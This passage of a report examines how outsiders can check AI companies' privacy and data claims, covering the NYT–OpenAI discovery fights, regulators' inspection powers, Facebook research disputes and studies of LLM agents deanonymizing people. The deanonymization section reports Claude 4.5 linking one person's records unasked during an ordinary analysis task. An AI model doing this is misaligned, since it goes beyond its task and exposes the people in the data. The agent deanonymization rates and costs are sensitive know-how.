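A sample of 20 million is therefore large enough to test the claim that regurgitation is rare, but it is less useful to individual publishers. The news plaintiffs consist of five groups, and if each accounted for four of the 20 cases, the confidence interval for any one group would run from about 1 to 10 cases. The publisher of a small magazine might find no examples in the sample even if ChatGPT regularly reproduced its articles.

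"Rare" can also describe a very large number of events. If one in a million ChatGPT replies had contained a copied passage in mid-2025, there would have been about 2,600 such replies a day.

These intervals account only for chance, and deletions can distort a sample of any size. The publishers allege that OpenAI replaced about 5% of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10%, although these figures add up to about 9%. If the deleted 5% were ten times as likely as the rest to contain a copied article, the original sample would have included about 29 cases, but the sample with replacements would include only about 20. Nobody can check whether the deleted conversations were different, since OpenAI says it cannot restore them.

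#### The protective order

Judge Wang relied on several safeguards for users. OpenAI had to produce only a small fraction of its logs, with identifying details removed, under a protective order. Such an order limits who may see evidence in a lawsuit and how they may use it. Typically, each side marks its sensitive documents as confidential, and the most sensitive go only to the other side's outside lawyers and approved experts. Recipients may use the material only for the lawsuit, and the court can punish anyone who leaks it.

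OpenAI says it added access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that were not directly relevant, so a Times reporter should be unable to browse the chats for stories. But a protective order does not make the text anonymous. An expert reading a conversation could still recognise a neighbour and learn their medical history, even if repeating it would be contempt of court.

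Protective orders let litigants obtain such sensitive records, but they also keep the contents from the public. The public version of the sanctions motion redacts the share of all ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had deleted, and most of what its witness said about its internal tests for regurgitation. The publishers' lawyers and the judges can read these passages, but everyone else has to wait for a ruling or a trial, and may learn nothing more if the parties settle.

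#### 19 billion redactions

OpenAI produced the sample on 15 December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing a month later, Judge Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand redactions per log, across about 15.4 million logs. OpenAI said it had modified its usual tool, and described the redactions as "intentionally robust". The judge said that OpenAI had added layers "to the point that the data is unusable".

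A week later, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions, when the publishers had only about a week left to gather evidence. They say the new version still hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search for their articles. If redaction hid half of the matches, reviewers would underestimate the rate by half. The party removing private details can therefore also remove evidence, deliberately or not. It would be safer to test the redaction tool on conversations known to contain the publishers' articles before applying it to the whole sample.

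#### The 78 million conversations and the sanctions motion

The publishers discovered that OpenAI already had other large collections of conversations without identifying details. On 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million of these conversations, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as "recently discovered". They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block the regurgitation of books and news articles, according to *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

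In their July motion, the publishers allege that by June 2023, before they sued, OpenAI had assembled 78 million of these conversations for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study and prevent regurgitation. If this is true, OpenAI had already done much of the work that it later described to the court as slow and expensive. In a sworn statement in May 2025, an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, said that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of conversation logs for specific content. The publishers allege that this was false, and that Monaco contradicted it when they questioned him again under oath in April 2026.

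Judge Wang had ordered the second round of questioning because Monaco gave inadequate answers in the first. She found that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination" of the company. The publishers also allege that OpenAI deliberately deceived the court for two years, but her finding covers only its conduct during the questioning.

They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20-million sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. They also want the jury to be told of this finding and OpenAI to pay some of their costs.

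OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In its formal response in August, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case". MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI considers the motion an attack on routine practices in a heavily contested case.

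OpenAI had also told the court that the additional collections came from the same pool of conversations as the 20-million sample, and were incomplete and unrepresentative. This is a reasonable statistical objection, because conversations from before the filter cannot show how often ChatGPT regurgitates articles with the filter on, however many there are. But they could show how often it did so before the filter, which also matters in a copyright case.

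In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been available for inspection since April 2025, on the machine that held its training data. The publishers reply that this makes no sense, since OpenAI had spent months opposing the release of the conversations. If both sides are right about the facts, the publishers had access to the evidence without knowing what it was. Anyone inspecting a company's records should therefore ask for a list of its datasets, with a description of what each contains and why the company created it.

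The sanctions motion appears to be undecided. OpenAI's list of developments in the case, which runs to 30 October 2026, includes no ruling on it, though the list mostly records OpenAI's successes. It includes a 6 October order granting OpenAI's request to strike out a study that the publishers had cited. OpenAI said the publishers' lawyers had funded the study without disclosing it. On 4 September, OpenAI asked Judge Stein to decide the copyright claims without a trial, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). He had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

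After almost three years, the public still has no independent figure for how often ChatGPT regurgitates news articles. The publishers count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences over these disputes alone. They have obtained records that no voluntary arrangement would have given them, but few customers could sustain the same effort. A hospital suing OpenAI or another provider over its patient notes would also need enough initial evidence to avoid dismissal before the provider had to produce its records.

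### Regulators' powers to inspect

Regulators can demand records without filing a lawsuit. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a European data protection authority can audit a company, order it to provide information, and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. It can therefore examine all six parts of a privacy promise, including whether chats are used for training and who reads them. It can also order the company to stop processing data or to delete it. A company that refuses access faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

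When an AI provider processes patient notes on behalf of a European hospital, Article 28 of the GDPR requires their contract to let the hospital, or an auditor it appoints, inspect how the provider handles the notes. Providers often offer a SOC 2 report first and limit inspections to cases where the report is not enough. Before signing, the hospital should check those limits and make sure that an inspection can cover training records as well as security.

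The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models. It can demand technical documents, including information about training data. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or by other means, including access to source code. It can fine developers for refusing to supply information or for supplying incorrect or misleading information. The Commission could use these powers to check a published summary of training data against the developer's internal records.

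The Digital Services Act also lets some outside researchers obtain data from online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. However many users a service has, researchers can't obtain its data under these rules until the Commission designates it, and the designation may cover only some of its functions.

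Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them, so a researcher could propose to study how a service spreads illegal content, but not whether it deleted one hospital's files. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security, but must suggest another way to give the researchers what they need.

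#### Confidentiality duties

Regulators can obtain sensitive records partly because the law restricts what they may reveal. Staff of GDPR authorities are bound by professional secrecy even after they leave. The AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, and the Digital Services Act imposes similar duties. Researchers approved under that act must publish their results free of charge, but not the confidential data behind them.

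An authority could therefore announce that a provider had trained on customers' chats without publishing any of them. Readers would still have to trust the authority's work, although the provider could challenge the decision in court. If the authority closed an investigation without explanation, readers would not know whether it had found nothing or had not investigated thoroughly.

#### Italy's demand to DeepSeek

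On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where it came from, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what information they had used to train their models. It gave them 20 days to answer.

The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

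The Garante acted much faster than the court in New York, but it did not get the answers it asked for. Its order could protect Italian users from further data collection without showing what DeepSeek had done with the data it already had. A regulator can most easily inspect a company that has offices, equipment or money within its reach. Before relying on a regulator to check a provider's promises, a hospital should find out which legal entity it is contracting with and where that entity keeps its records.

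## Judging a refusal to disclose on grounds of privacy

A researcher, journalist or customer asks a company for records, and the company refuses, saying that releasing them would violate its users' privacy. Most such refusals never reach a court or a regulator, so the outsider has to judge whether the company is protecting its users, itself, or both. Evidence of one motive does not rule out the other.

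### The case for refusing

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million search queries from over 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced each user's name with a number, but used the same number for all of that person's searches. Reporters soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia. AOL removed the file within days, but people had already copied it, and it is still available.

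Even film ratings, which seem more harmless than searches, can reveal private information. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) compared anonymous ratings by 500,000 Netflix subscribers with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. They identified the records of known users and uncovered those users' apparent political preferences.

Such work used to require experts and custom software. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated both cases with AI agents that had only general instructions. In the Netflix test, an agent received a few of one person's ratings, with the dates and some of the scores altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 users. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the 2008 method. With eight, GPT-5 succeeded 99% of the time. Claude 4.5 did slightly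 worse than the 2008 method with two ratings, but about as well with eight.

For the AOL test, Ko and colleagues picked 40 search histories rich in clues about places, jobs and interests, leaving out people who had searched for their own names. An agent with web access named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm.

Agents can also identify people from what they write. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names and links. Their agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), for $1–4 per profile. About one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. All 338 users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they had probably revealed more than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous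 accounts would be harder to identify.

Other experiments used material closer to chat logs. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, and Lermen and colleagues later identified nine of 33 scientists. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked, and it correctly named one person. They caution that such case studies show that identification is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

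Even a low identification rate would matter in a large release. If agents could identify one person in 1,000, publishing the chats of five million people would expose 5,000 of them. Checking all five million would cost $5–20 million at the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, but a stalker is interested in only one person and already knows a lot about them.

An honest researcher could also expose someone by accident. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small artificial tables with one person in common and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 77% of cases, although nobody had asked it to. An instruction to protect privacy reduced this to 7%.

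Users have not agreed to let outsiders read their chats. Fox News quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying that people use ChatGPT to handle "some of the most personal parts of their lives". Their chats also describe spouses, colleagues and patients, who never accepted any terms of service.

This evidence counts most against publication. AOL's mistake was to give the records to everyone, permanently. An auditor who reads chats on the company's premises might still recognise someone, but cannot run thousands of profiles through an agent or post them online. The risk of re-identification is therefore a strong argument for refusing to publish records, but a weaker one for refusing to let anyone see them.

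### The case for suspicion

#### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In 2020 researchers at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed to send them copies of the advertisements they saw on Facebook. Their project, the Ad Observatory, used these copies to study political advertising. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts.

Clark (2021), a Facebook product director, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* that the extension collected usernames, links to profiles and information about people who had not installed it. Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched it, and in October 2020 gave them 45 days to stop. Clark added that the company had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order".

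Facebook had reason to be careful. It had paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle with the FTC over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data through an academic's quiz app. The app collected data from people who had agreed to share it when they took the quiz, and also from their friends, who had not agreed.

Facebook soon changed its explanation, however. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, Facebook told Wired that the researchers had broken the company's own privacy terms, written in response to the order, rather than the order itself. Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, still objected to the original explanation, writing to Mark Zuckerberg that it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the order required the ban. The order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and Levine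 hoped that Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

The claim about people who had not consented also looked weaker. The Next Web's *Academics slam Facebook for shutting out research into political ads* reports that Laura Edelson, the lead researcher, said these "users" were advertisers who had agreed to make their ads public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and how it asked users for consent before recommending it. Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* states that the extension collected ads and details of their targeting, but no personal posts or information about friends. Mozilla was not neutral, since it complains in the same article that Facebook had blocked one of Mozilla's tools in 2019. But the extension's code was public, so anyone who doubted Mozilla could read it.

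None of this establishes Facebook's motive. The company was enforcing a rule it had pointed out a year earlier. But Edelson wrote in a post, which Verdict reproduces, that she was studying whether Facebook amplified partisan misinformation, so the company also had something to lose.

#### The dataset that left out half of Facebook's US users

Researchers who instead use a company's own data have to trust the company to prepare it properly. In February 2020 Facebook gave Social Science One, a consortium of academics, an anonymised dataset about the links its users saw and clicked. Facebook had accidentally left out Americans with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, which quotes the Washington Post, reports that at least 110 researchers received the data and that dozens of papers relied on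 it.

Nobody reported the error for about 18 months. Then Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the dataset with figures that Facebook had published about its most popular posts and found that they did not match. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that Facebook apologised and that researchers said they had lost months of work. One apparently worried that Facebook was undermining the research on purpose.

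The error made Facebook look worse, which suggests that it was unintentional. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) recalculated the share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018. The share was 10% in the flawed data and 7% in the corrected data.

But a representative sample from the research company Nielsen put the share at only 2.5%. The figures differed because the dataset included only links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, and people are more likely to share fake news they see than other news. A cut-off like this helps to keep private links out of the data. Facebook had disclosed the cut-off, but it still distorted the result more than the mistake did.

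### Questions to ask about a refusal

An outsider can start with what the company does with the data. OpenAI cited users' privacy when the New York Times sought 20 million conversations, yet it pays contractors to read chats. In the suit that MediaPost describes, OpenAI argues that users agreed their prompts could go to third parties. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that every provider he reviewed reserves the right to have people read conversations. Such a provider can't object to human reading in itself, though it can argue that its own reviewers work under its supervision.

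The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. The parents had made the chats an issue by suing, so OpenAI was entitled to answer. But if a full reading is needed to judge the company fairly, its critics can argue that they need access to full chat histories too.

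Outsiders also may not need all the records to check a claim. In 2021 Facebook published rankings of websites and posts by how many of its US users had seen them. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) checked the rankings against news feeds shared by a much smaller panel of volunteers and found a similar top 20. A small sample of consenting users can therefore be enough to check a claim about what is common. It is little use for rare events, which also tend to disappear from the aggregated usage reports that AI companies publish. For a question about one person, such as whether Anthropic trained Claude on Mestre's files, a trusted reader could examine the records and report only the answer.

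If the company offered a safer method, the outsider should check whether that method would have answered the same question. Clark writes that Facebook offered the New York researchers a more comprehensive dataset on ad targeting, which they declined. A letter from three US senators (Office of Senator Warner, 2021) cites reports that this dataset covered only the three months before the November 2020 election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people. It would have been useful for studying large campaigns in that election, but not ads aimed at very small groups or anything that ran in 2021. The researchers' refusal is therefore weak evidence that they did not care about privacy. Ingram reports that in May 2022 Facebook's parent company said it would give approved academics detailed targeting information about political ads, so it evidently found a form of access it could accept.

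Users may have their own views on disclosure. Law360 reports a class action in which two ChatGPT users object to "strangers" reading their conversations. This supports OpenAI's argument that its users expect privacy, even though their complaint is about OpenAI. The Ad Observer volunteers, however, installed the extension to share what they saw. Neither group is typical. A company that says its users would object is guessing unless it has asked a random sample of them.

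A refusal may cover facts about the company as well as personal details. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Owen (2026) reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that victims, their families and the province sued OpenAI, which fought to keep the killer's ChatGPT conversations secret. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to release the conversations with most of the redactions removed.

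According to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026), the judge found a blanket request for secrecy particularly inappropriate because the media had already reported many of the messages. She allowed the narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested, covering weapons instructions and some identifying details. This seems the right way to divide such records, because they contain both the user's private words and the chatbot's replies, which are evidence about the company's product.

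An outsider has good reason to be suspicious if a company cites privacy to withhold information that identifies nobody. In 2021 Facebook shelved a report on its most viewed posts, in which the top link was a news story suggesting that a COVID-19 vaccine may have been involved in a doctor's death. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the company said it had wanted to make "key fixes to the system" first. It did not cite privacy, which would have been an implausible reason to withhold a list of popular links. The share of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had deleted, which is blacked out in the New York Times case, is also a fact about the company and identifies no user.

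### Disagreements about facts and about values

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accuses Facebook of "privacywashing", or presenting an attack on its critics as a defence of its users. It says people are entitled to share their own experience of a platform. Researchers mostly want reliable access to data. Alex Abdo of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented Edelson, asked Facebook to add to its terms an exception for research that protects privacy. Nathaniel Persily, a former co-chair of Social Science One, called the flawed dataset an outrage and wants governments to force companies to build secure systems for sharing data.

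Developers emphasise their promises to users. Clark accepts that the Ad Observatory may have been well-intentioned, but argues that this does not excuse breaking rules that protect other people. OpenAI said that the court order to preserve deleted chats "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users". VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for 'AI privilege' as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI's chief executive wants the law to give conversations with AI special protection. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". This is a fair objection to keeping chats longer than users need them, but it is too simple as a general claim because many users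 want to return to old chats.

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Levine's letter settled whether the FTC's order required the ban, and the extension's code showed what it collected. Nobody knows how often agents could identify ordinary users from de-identified chats. Researchers could find out by testing agents on a random sample of consenting users.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. EFF and Facebook could agree about what every line of the extension's code does and still disagree about whether a company may stop its users from sharing what appears on their screens. People also disagree about whether one person's consent is enough when a record mentions someone else, and about how much risk to a few users is acceptable to learn something that affects millions. A company should not settle these questions alone when the records might embarrass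 it.

### Reporting a claim that nobody has checked

If the company still refuses, its claim remains neither confirmed nor refuted. Anyone who repeats the claim should state who makes it, what anyone has tested, and what the company withheld and why. For example, a hospital might write this about its AI provider:

"The provider says it deletes our patient notes within 30 days. We sent it five fictitious notes and, after 30 days, could not retrieve them from our own account or another one. The provider did not let us search its backups, because they contain other customers' data."

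This is longer than "the provider deletes our notes within 30 days", but a reader can see that the test covered the provider's product and not its backups. If the provider gave no reason for refusing, the hospital should say so instead of supplying one.

The word "confirmed" is misleading when the company has only repeated its own claim, and "admitted" implies that it did something wrong. "There is no evidence that the provider kept the notes" could mean that someone searched the backups and found nothing, or that nobody was able to look, so it is better to say which. "Unverified" can sound like a polite word for "false", so it needs an explanation of what prevented the check.

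Researchers should be equally open about their own figures. Lermen and colleagues report identifying nine of the 33 scientists in Anthropic's interviews, but they had to judge the matches by hand and state that the exact accuracy "cannot be fully verified". The academics who used Facebook's dataset could have written that Facebook supplied the data and that they could not check whether it covered all US users. Readers would then have known where an error might be, though not that there was one.

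An unchecked claim also needs a date, because new evidence may appear. When Facebook corrected its dataset, Allen, Mobius and colleagues repeated their analysis and published the old and new figures side by side, so readers could see which results had changed.
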